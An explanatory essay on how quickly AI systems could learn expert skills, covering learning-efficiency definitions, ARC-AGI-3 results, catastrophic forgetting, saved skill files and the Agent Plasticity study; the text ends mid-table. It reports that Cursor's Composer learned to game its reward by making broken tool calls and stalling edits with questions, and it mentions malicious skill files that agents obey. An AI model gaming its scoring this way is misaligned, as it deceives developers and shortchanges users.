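# Whether AI with human-level general skills could quickly acquire expert abilities such as science, software engineering and quantitative trading

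## What the question asks and the terms it uses

An AI system with the general abilities of a capable person would not at first be an expert in anything. People need years of study and practice to reach professional skill, and researchers disagree about how much of that time an AI would need. Forecasts of the technology depend on the answer. Companies and governments would have little warning if a system could master biology or finance within days of its arrival, but much more if it needed years.

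*Human-level general skills*, the starting point, are the abilities of a capable adult across most mental tasks, without expert training in any field. *Expert ability*, the end point, is performance at the level of good professionals in a field.

Suppose an AI is as able as a bright, widely read adult with no professional training, and its owner tells it to become a software engineer, a biologist or a trader. Whether this takes days or years depends partly on the learner and partly on the job. A programmer can run code and see within seconds that it fails, while a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow. A trader who made money last year cannot easily tell whether the profit came from a good method or from luck.

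The same question arises about people. A post on the forum LessWrong, *There are only four skills*, asks why some people can reach an expert standard fairly quickly in work as different as preparing a legal defense and renovating a bathroom, while others would need months or years of groundwork before they could start. For AI, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, written when most experts still thought human-level machines were decades away, considers it plausible that AI systems could become major actors in the world within days or weeks. Part of its argument is that there is no meaningful lower limit known for the time needed to reach superhuman ability. This leaves open the possibility that it would take only days, but gives no reason to expect days rather than years.

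### Three meanings of "quickly"

Acquiring a skill quickly can mean reaching competence in little calendar time, learning from few examples or attempts, or spending little on computing, data and staff. *Learning efficiency* is how much a system improves at a task for a given amount of experience or cost, and some researchers define intelligence by it. *Sample efficiency* is how much the system improves for a given number of examples or attempts, regardless of computing cost.

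An AI can learn quickly in calendar time while needing far more data than a person, as language learning shows. A child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), and developers train language models on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The main stage of that training takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. If a model trains for three months on 1,000 times as many words as the child meets, it processes more than a billion words a day. A child hearing and reading at the usual rate would need 13,000 years to get through all of that training material. In this example, the model is about fifty times faster than the child in calendar time but needs a thousand times as many words. Developing a leading system from scratch also costs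 hundreds of millions of dollars, though the developer pays for the training only once, however many copies then run.

The comparison is rough, because children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, and no thirteen-year-old has a model's knowledge of case law or organic chemistry. But it shows why a claim that AI "learns fast" or "learns slowly" is hard to assess on its own. Poor sample efficiency matters far less in a field where a computer can generate millions of practice examples than in one where each new data point takes a month in a laboratory.

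Whoever does better in the first few hours of a task can also differ from whoever does better over a working week. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. With two hours to work, the top AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the humans outscored the agents two to one. Much stronger systems have since replaced those agents, so these scores no longer describe the state of the art.

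### How present models learn and work

Today's leading systems are built on neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's *weights* are the numbers that record those strengths. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage. The model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a base model with wide knowledge that is not specialized for any particular task. Developers then refine the model. They may train it further on a chosen collection, such as radiological images, to improve its work in that domain. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt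 is scored, and the model's weights are adjusted to favor what scored well.

The score can come from human judgments or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. With an automatic check, nobody has to read each attempt, so developers can train at great scale wherever a reliable check exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later stage of training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

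A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, but it can still learn in a limited sense from material it is given during a task. This is called *in-context learning*. For example, a user who pastes in the manual for an unfamiliar programming language will often get working code in that language a minute later. Because the weights haven't changed, the next session starts without the manual.

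A talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, distinguishes intelligence from expertise. Intelligence is the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem from the material at hand, while expertise is reliable and efficient action with judgment in one domain. Someone with long experience can read a huge bug report and pick out the few places where the fault probably lies. A leading model can reason through such a report the first time it sees one, but its successive sessions remain largely independent, so it may handle the hundredth report no better than the first. *Continual learning*, which would fill this gap, is learning that continues while a system is in use and lasts from one task to the next.

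A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To do a job, it needs a *harness*, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "scaffolding"). For example, a harness can run code the model writes and return any error message, or save notes for later sessions. An *agent* is a model with a harness that lets it act over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a trading account. The same model can perform quite differently in different harnesses, which makes it hard to say what the model itself can do.

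### Why "human-level" fits present systems badly

The example assumed an AI with the all-round ability of a capable adult, which no existing system has. Current systems are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, a pattern researchers call "jagged".

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives AI systems a total score across ten domains of intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and perception. It takes a well-educated adult as its standard and adapts psychological tests for people to each domain. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, with a severe weakness in storing long-term memories. The total is useful for tracking progress, but it hides which abilities a system lacks. A system without lasting memory could earn the same score as one without arithmetic, yet the two would differ greatly in how well they could learn expert work. Google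 DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead treats intelligence as continuous and many-dimensional, and proposes comparing AI systems with people on each ability separately.

The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which people the AI is compared with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that researchers often compare models with whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators. The paper proposes placing each of 18 abilities and areas of knowledge on a scale tied to the whole human population. Nearly everyone succeeds at level 0, and roughly one person in *B*⁵ succeeds at level 5, where *B* is a base that the researchers fit to human test results. If *B* were 10, level 3 would mean one person in a thousand and level 5 one in a hundred thousand. A description such as "level 5 in chemistry, level 1 in counting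 objects" gives information that "human-level" leaves out.

The unevenness also appears within single occupations. OpenAI tested its own coding agents on AI research in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a 2026 figure from Stanford's AI Index cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

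*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper from November, provides the sharpest measurement of the low end. It introduces a test of 544 questions that are easy for people but that models sometimes get wrong. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private to limit the risk that models learn the answers in training. One released question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change the names, wording or layout.

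The researchers put every question to each model six times and scored the answers in two ways. The ordinary score is the share of single answers that are right. The strict score applies to a family of four questions, and is the chance that four answers drawn from the six for each question, sixteen in all, are all right. If a model gets *c* of its six answers to a question right, the chance for that question is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), and the family's score is the product of these chances across its four questions. If a model gets one of its six answers to one question wrong, the family's score falls to 5/15, or a third, even if all its answers to the other three questions are right.

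The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single answers. On the strict score they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few questions that it failed almost every time, and it almost never failed the rest. It gave the right answer 97.8% of the time, so if its errors had been independent, it would have got sixteen in a row right only about 70% of the time, much less often than it did. Across all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

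On single answers, the models do at least as well as people. The human raters, who worked without calculators or search, got 90.8% of the original questions right with one attempt at each. Nobody measured how often a person would be right sixteen times in a row, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. Kelly and colleagues also picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the test overstates how often models fail at everyday requests.

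Even with these reservations, people and models differed in which questions they answered well. People did best on the visual questions and worst on those involving mathematics, step-by-step procedures and reasoning. The models showed the reverse order, and errors of visual perception made up 73% of their wrong answers. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort added 42 points to its strict score on mathematical and procedural questions and 3 points on visual ones. An AI biologist that had to count overlapping colonies on a plate would depend on visual perception, the ability that longer reasoning improves least.

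AI systems may therefore become expert in some fields before they reach human level in general skills. Present systems can do expert mathematics but can't yet count mugs dependably. It is still useful to assume a system with the all-round skills of the adult in the example, because this separates how fast a system learns from what it can already do. Evidence from real systems needs careful interpretation here, since a real system's weaknesses may slow its learning in ways the imagined system would avoid, and its strengths may give it a head start.

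### Self-improvement and generality

Another question is whether the AI must improve itself before it can quickly acquire expert abilities. *Self-improvement* means that an AI system raises its own abilities, or those of its successors, by doing AI research. Keeping better notes on a task does not count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed technology research and economic productivity among the "superpowers" of a superintelligent machine, and on one reading, the machine would gain these only after making itself far smarter. If that is right, how soon it reaches expert ability depends mainly on how AI research goes. But a system could become an expert biologist or trader without changing its own design if ordinary training and practice are enough.

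Another issue is whether one general system must have all the skills. A trading firm could use one program to forecast prices, another to place orders and a third to limit losses, none of them able to do the others' work. The line between general and specialized systems is blurred in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes some models that predict the structures of biological molecules as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to several related tasks. Whether a single general system has an advantage depends largely on *transfer*, the improvement in one task that comes from having learned another. If transfer is strong, a system that has mastered software engineering has less left to learn in biology or trading. Otherwise it must learn each field almost from the beginning, and a collection of specialized systems may reach expert level just as fast.

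## Having a skill and being able to learn one

Researchers mainly define general intelligence either by what a system can already do or by how efficiently it learns. An AI with the abilities of a capable adult who has no profession would at first fail most tests of professional skill, but it might do very well on a test of learning.

OpenAI's founding charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by what systems can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) credits this definition with connecting an abstract debate to AI's effect on work, which society cares about. But economic value is a doubtful measure of thinking. An employer may replace a worker with a system that is merely cheaper, and a system may match human thought in areas where nobody pays for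 the work.

The charter's definition also doesn't depend on how a system acquired its skills. A company could meet it by spending ten years training a separate program for each occupation, or by building a system that learns each occupation in an afternoon.

### Chollet's definition

The main alternative comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. The definition has four parts. Skill is how well the system performs a task. Priors are what it knows or has built in before it starts. Experience is the practice it then gets. Generalization difficulty is how far the task departs from anything its priors and practice prepared it for. In outline, each task contributes

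skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages these contributions over the range of tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that nobody told them about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

Priors and experience are in the denominator because a developer can use either to raise a system's skill. With unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge, a system can perform well at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle a new one.

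In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who had worked at Google and OpenAI and now leads the AI company SSI. Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. If both students reached about the same standard and neither knew much beforehand, Chollet's ratio would be almost a hundred times higher for the second student, even though the two would score about the same in a contest.

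Sutskever thought the models of the time resembled the student who had practiced for 10,000 hours. Developers gathered every contest problem they could find, generated variations, and trained the models on all of them. He offered this as a reason a model could do well on hard tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

Chollet's own tests ran into the same difficulty. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Every puzzle was unique, and the official ones were secret, so memorizing answers could not help. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, describes a way around this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer can have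 a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. By the time the model is tested on the secret puzzles, it has practiced on many similar ones. The foundation believes this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it noticed that the model correctly used the test's number code for colors (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the code.

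### Objections to defining intelligence as learning

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that many studies find children learn better than adults, so the definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chen also objects that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power. This seems to be a misreading. Chollet wants testers to control for experience because it is so unequal.

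Most of these objections concern the word "intelligence". Even without using that word, a forecaster who wants to know how soon an AI could become a competent biologist needs to know how efficiently the AI learns.

Chen's point that learners do not improve at a constant rate does bear on the forecast. Student A may learn the first 90% of a subject faster than student B but the rest more slowly. A short test would favor A, but expert ability comes late in the learning process, when B is faster. A system that picks up the basics of a field in an hour may therefore still be far from professional standard.

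People's priors are also hard to identify. Sutskever suggested to Patel that evolution has given people a lot of help with vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but has been able to see cars well since early childhood. People also learn mathematics and programming well, even though these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever took this as evidence that people have a better way of learning than the models of 2025 had.

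### A mind that can learn every job

Sutskever carried this emphasis on learning into the definition of superintelligence. By the standard of being able to do everything, he said, a human being is not an AGI, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning to make up for it. He imagined producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old", a great student who knows very little, and sending it off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel restated the idea as a mind that can learn to do every job, as opposed to a finished mind that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed. Such a system would join an organization much as a new employee does and go through a period of trial and error. (Patel added that many copies could learn different jobs at once and then combine what they had learned.)

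By this definition, an AI could be superintelligent before it had any professional skills. Sutskever didn't estimate how long such an AI would take to learn a job. The closest human comparison in the conversation is Patel's guess that people hired at SSI, who are already trained researchers, become net productive after about six months.

Three months later, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposed a similar goal for the whole field. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is the ability to learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to learn useful tasks they cannot do. Goldfeder and colleagues judge a system by how long it takes to learn a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn. They object that testing a system against the OpenAI charter would mean checking it against an ever-growing list of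 jobs. Because there is no end to the possible skills, they would measure the speed of learning instead.

They consider Chollet's definition the closest to theirs but reject his view that researchers should compare machines with people. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, yet chess programs beat him easily. They argue that he is good only by human standards, that humans are bad at chess, and that a measure that stopped at human level would miss most of the range of ability.

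Goldfeder and colleagues do not provide a test for their proposal. They leave open which tasks count as useful and how much data or computing a learner may use in the time measured. Without limits on data and computing, their measure cannot separate speed in calendar time from sample efficiency. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, avoids this problem by counting attempts.

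### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small, purpose-built video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and has at most five keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes do not matter. The player gets no instructions and must find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. In the prompt, AI models are told little more than that they are playing a game and should try to win.

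The designers made most prior knowledge useless. The games rely only on what nearly everyone understands from early life, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

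Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation keeps 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its annual competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones, and different from them so that practice on the public set would help less.

To find out how well people play the games, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test center in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and nobody could play the same game twice. A typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

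The foundation scores each level as (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level and *a* is the number the AI used. An AI that uses twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, so it can finish every level and still have a low score. The foundation limits how much credit an AI can gain by beating the human figure, gives later levels more weight, and averages the results over all the games. It also stops an AI that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, when finishing would earn only 4%.

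The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one, not that a typical person could. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives success rates for the public games, which are the easier ones. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across the 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. The human baseline for each level is the median of only those who completed it, so it reflects a somewhat select group.

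### From below 1% to 100%

When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better. To find out why, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings of these two models' games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Both models kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. They often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that the model still finished it in 37 actions. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model, now confident in its theory, never recovered. Here again, skill at a task hid poor learning, this time within minutes.

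Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on July 9 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on July 24. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

The foundation's standard harness gives the model the current picture and its previous reply, so at every move the model has to write down whatever it will need later, and it loses the rest of its reasoning. The "provider adapter" uses two memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condenses the history when it gets too long. Neither is specific to games. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score and total cost for the 55 private games at each level of reasoning effort.

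| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the provider adapter but matters a great deal with the standard harness, where the model never gets close to 100%. Astra could evidently work out the rules of nearly all the games, and most of its trouble under the standard harness came from losing its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI had described the same problem with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard,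 GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

It is debatable which figure is fairer. The human players remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, which is a reason to use the provider adapter when comparing AI with people. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage with the minimal setup, and that using the same setup for every company allows a fair comparison between them. It now publishes both figures.

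A harness designed around particular games may not help on others. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left the model at 0% on another. For this reason the foundation does not accept results on the public games as evidence of progress, and it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The same reservation applies to NVIDIA's (2026) report that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on the public games.

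### Learning faster than people, at a price

Astra also learned from less experience than people did. With the provider adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says the test's makers had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need far more exploration than a person. But once a leading model has understood a game, it plays about as efficiently as people do.

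Astra's notes partly show how it does this. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When researchers also let it write and run code, it built a set of small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols as it encountered them, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

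The comparison counts only actions. Astra could think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, so the result is evidence only of sample efficiency. At high effort with the provider adapter, Astra cost about $340 a game. The human players received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. At the 42% success rate on the public games, that is roughly $35 per finished game, or about a tenth of what Astra cost.

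Other companies have since caught up. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2's perfect score again came with a provider adapter. Not all recent models have this ability yet. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% in September, but xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% that month and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October. These models' scores are much closer on the older grid puzzles, with Haiku 5.5 and Grok 4.7 both at about 90% on ARC-AGI-1.

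Smaller systems can do well if people build them for the task. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs an openly available model on a single graphics card with no internet connection and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which it can consult after the original exchange is no longer in the model's context. It does not change its weights in response to the test games. The score is partly due to the designers, who chose this method with these games in mind.

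### From games to professions

Critics say tests like these measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. According to Aguilera Briones, the usual reply is that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must have a real gap in its abilities. This was a good reply in March, when every model failed, but it is much weaker now that several have passed, because a system without the gap and a system with a special aptitude for such puzzles would both pass.

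Training could have produced that kind of aptitude. The foundation released a preview with public examples of the format in the summer of 2025, and developers could then have trained models on large numbers of invented games. The foundation believes they did the same with the earlier puzzles. The private games differ enough from the public ones to rule out simple memorization, but practice at exploring small grid worlds would still help. In Chollet's terms, that practice would count as experience the human players did not have. The foundation tries to exclude systems that their makers have specially prepared, but it had to infer what Gemini's training contained from a stray remark about colors.

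Even on the least generous reading, the results show that an AI can enter a small world it has never seen, with no instructions, and work out the rules and the goal in fewer actions than most successful human players need. People who argued before September 2026 that models would inevitably need far more trials than humans can now make that argument only for some narrower class of tasks.

Professions differ from these games in ways that matter for learning. The foundation says its games have fixed goals and are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. A player who sees a key rotate an object once has learned what the key does there, but a doctor who sees a patient recover after taking a drug has learned much less, since the patient might have recovered anyway. The games also contain everything a player needs to win, and the designers built them so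 that outside knowledge would not help, whereas a lawyer or an engineer relies on a large body of knowledge that nobody could rediscover by trial and error.

The other difference is time. Most people finish or give up on one of these games in under ten minutes, and they don't need to remember anything from it for the next. Patel's new employees need six months, and they have to remember what they learned in the first week and combine it with what they learn in the twentieth. A comparable test for a profession would give an AI and a group of human trainees the same unfamiliar job, count the attempts each needed to reach a working professional's standard, and run long enough that a learner who forgot the first month would fail.

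## How an AI system takes on a new skill

To become an expert, an AI system has to retain what it learns, and whether it does depends on where it stores that learning. Further training puts a skill into the model's weights. What the model reads goes into its context, where it stays until the session ends. An agent can also save notes, programs and written procedures in files that it opens in later sessions.

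Suppose an insurance company wants an agent to settle claims by the company's rules. The company could train a model on thousands of past claims, paste the rulebook into every session, or let the agent keep a file of procedures and correct it after each mistake. Any of these might work on the first day, but they cost different amounts and fail in different ways.

### Further training and catastrophic forgetting

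A developer can teach a model a new skill by training it further on examples of good work or on scored attempts, as in the later stages of the model's original development. The developer can adjust all of the model's weights, or freeze them and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, which costs less and can be merged into the model afterwards. Every copy of the trained model has the skill, can use it without looking anything up, and keeps it unless later training damages it.

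Training a model in a new skill takes data and computing time. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that once a model is in use, a bigger drawback is that changing its weights invalidates its benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals, which all apply to one exact set of weights. If a hospital let its model train itself every night, it would be using an untested model each day.

The best-known failure is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns something new. A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so an adjustment that helps with new material can damage its knowledge of old material, and the new examples don't reveal the damage. Pretraining largely avoids the problem by mixing all subjects together, but a system that learns on the job learns them one after another.

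O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how well a model retains facts, the simplest kind of knowledge, as it learns new ones. They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained a small open model on twenty of them, one after another. Then they tested it on the first nineteen, using questions that had not appeared in training. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating the same statement, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples of each fact.

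How well the model remembered a fact depended on how the researchers taught the facts that came after it. Teaching ten later facts with varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while using varied examples for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. Even when repeated-statement training left the model unable to answer any question about a fact, the model typically kept 69% of the extra likelihood that training had given to the sentence stating it.

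Researchers have several partial remedies for forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) describes rehearsal, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training, and cites work in which larger language models forgot more than smaller ones. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) reviews research which found that adapters forget less than full retraining but also learn less. O'Neill and colleagues forced each new adapter to work in a different direction from the earlier ones and got 46.7% on their harder questions, barely above the 44.4% they got without this constraint.

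Specialized industrial models have done better. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, trained models to predict when machines need maintenance, using five years of Bosch data on 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at those still in production, and factories often cannot store all the old sensor data for retraining. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to a range of alternatives, including ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration. However, the job stayed the same throughout, and learning accounting after chemistry is a larger change than learning a new product on a familiar production line.

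### Learning by a system and replacement by a successor

When people say that AI "learned" something in a given year, they usually mean that a developer trained and released a better model. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose this way during 2026, as new models replaced Claude Opus 4.6, which did not itself improve over the summer.

Most of the skills that AI gained between 2023 and 2026 came from such replacement, so the speed of that progress is evidence of the developers' work as well as the models' own ability to learn. A developer's staff spends months choosing training data and building practice tasks for a successor, and users get its new skills only when the developer decides to release it. The insurance company would have to hope that the next model was better at its kind of claims, since no developer is likely to have trained on its private rules.

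For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a model learned a skill on the job or arrived with it. A new model that can trade profitably affects its competitors the same way in either case. But a fast series of new models doesn't show that any one of them could master an unfamiliar profession on its own.

One widely used product, the coding model Composer, falls between the two cases. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains the model on its users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, converts their responses into scores, adjusts all the model's weights, and checks that the new version hasn't lost abilities before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. In Cursor's own comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed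 in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

These gains are modest, but they show that a company can keep changing the weights of a deployed model without ruining it. The method can also teach the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the scoring in both cases.

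Composer's training requires large batches of data from many users, because the signal from any one user is noisy. A programmer who corrects it can't be sure it will still apply the correction the next day. A system that learned a job as an employee does would need to retain that single correction.

### Reading the material

A model can use a single correction without further training if the correction is included in its input. This in-context learning works with a record of past mistakes as well as with a manual, but someone has to supply the record again in the next session.

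Giving a model a plain fact in its prompt works far better than the training methods that O'Neill and colleagues tried. The original model answered 4% of their questions acceptably without the relevant fact and 91% with the fact in its prompt. They graded these answers more leniently than those behind the 46% reported above, so comparing 91% with 46% overstates the difference. Putting the fact in the prompt also required no training and damaged nothing else.

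A model that learns a skill from written material has to process that material again in every session. A professional's working knowledge would fill many manuals, and a model can take in only so much at once. Old transcripts also make poor manuals. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning by Doing* that a transcript is long, is full of details from one case, and may contain data that a later user must not see.

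### Saving notes, tools and procedures

Saving lessons to files gives an agent less to read, because it can keep the lesson and discard the transcript. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a saved skill as a document of instructions, any supporting material such as templates or programs, and a statement of when to use it. In a common format that Anthropic published in 2025, the agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the rest if the skill seems relevant.

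People write many of these files, but agents can also write them from their own successes and failures. A file lasts until someone deletes it. Its owner can read it, correct it or give it to a different model, none of which is easy with a change to the weights. SkillsMP, the largest of the public collections that Zhou and colleagues list, has more than 700,000 skills.

A file can also be wrong or out of date, and an agent may never open the right one. Chalef and colleagues cite a study that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. An agent treats a malicious skill file as instructions, and the agent may have access to a bank account.

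### Agent Plasticity

The most direct test of learning through saved files is *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, October 2026). Models played chess, Go and Hex (on small boards) and the dungeon game NetHack with their weights frozen. Each game began in a fresh session, so a model could carry forward only the programs, strategies and notes it had saved.

In the harder of two chess settings, each round began with 16 training games against Stockfish, a strong chess program that the researchers had weakened to various levels. Stockfish at its highest skill setting then graded every move, and the model studied the games and grades and revised its files before the next round. It played 320 training games over twenty rounds. At the start and after every revision, it also played 12 held-out games against opponents from a similar range and 12 against a stronger one. It never saw the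 records or results of these games while revising.

Singh and colleagues define *agent plasticity* as

(held-out score after learning − held-out score before) ÷ cost of learning

The researchers report each model's improvement in points gained per $1,000, so a model that gains 30 points for $100 gets 300. The cost covers the training games and all revisions, including rejected ones. An agent that has stopped improving keeps spending money, so its points per $1,000 would fall the longer the experiment ran. For their main results, the researchers therefore fitted a curve to each model's scores and measured only up to the point where the model had made 90% of its gain.

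In hard chess, counting a draw as half a win, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 25.0% to 66.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began near zero and reached 36.9%. The final scores are averages over five rounds, but each starting score comes from only 12 games, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. In Go, Fable 5 rose from 20% to 80% against opponents at familiar levels and from 0% to 50% against a stronger one. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent.

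Accounting for cost changes the ranking, and the ranking is different again in NetHack. The table shows plasticity across the three board games combined, and mean NetHack scores for the first three and last five rounds of a forty-round run.

| Model | Board games, points per $1,000 | NetHack score, early | NetHack score, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 | 570 | 420 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
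| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | not tested | not tested |
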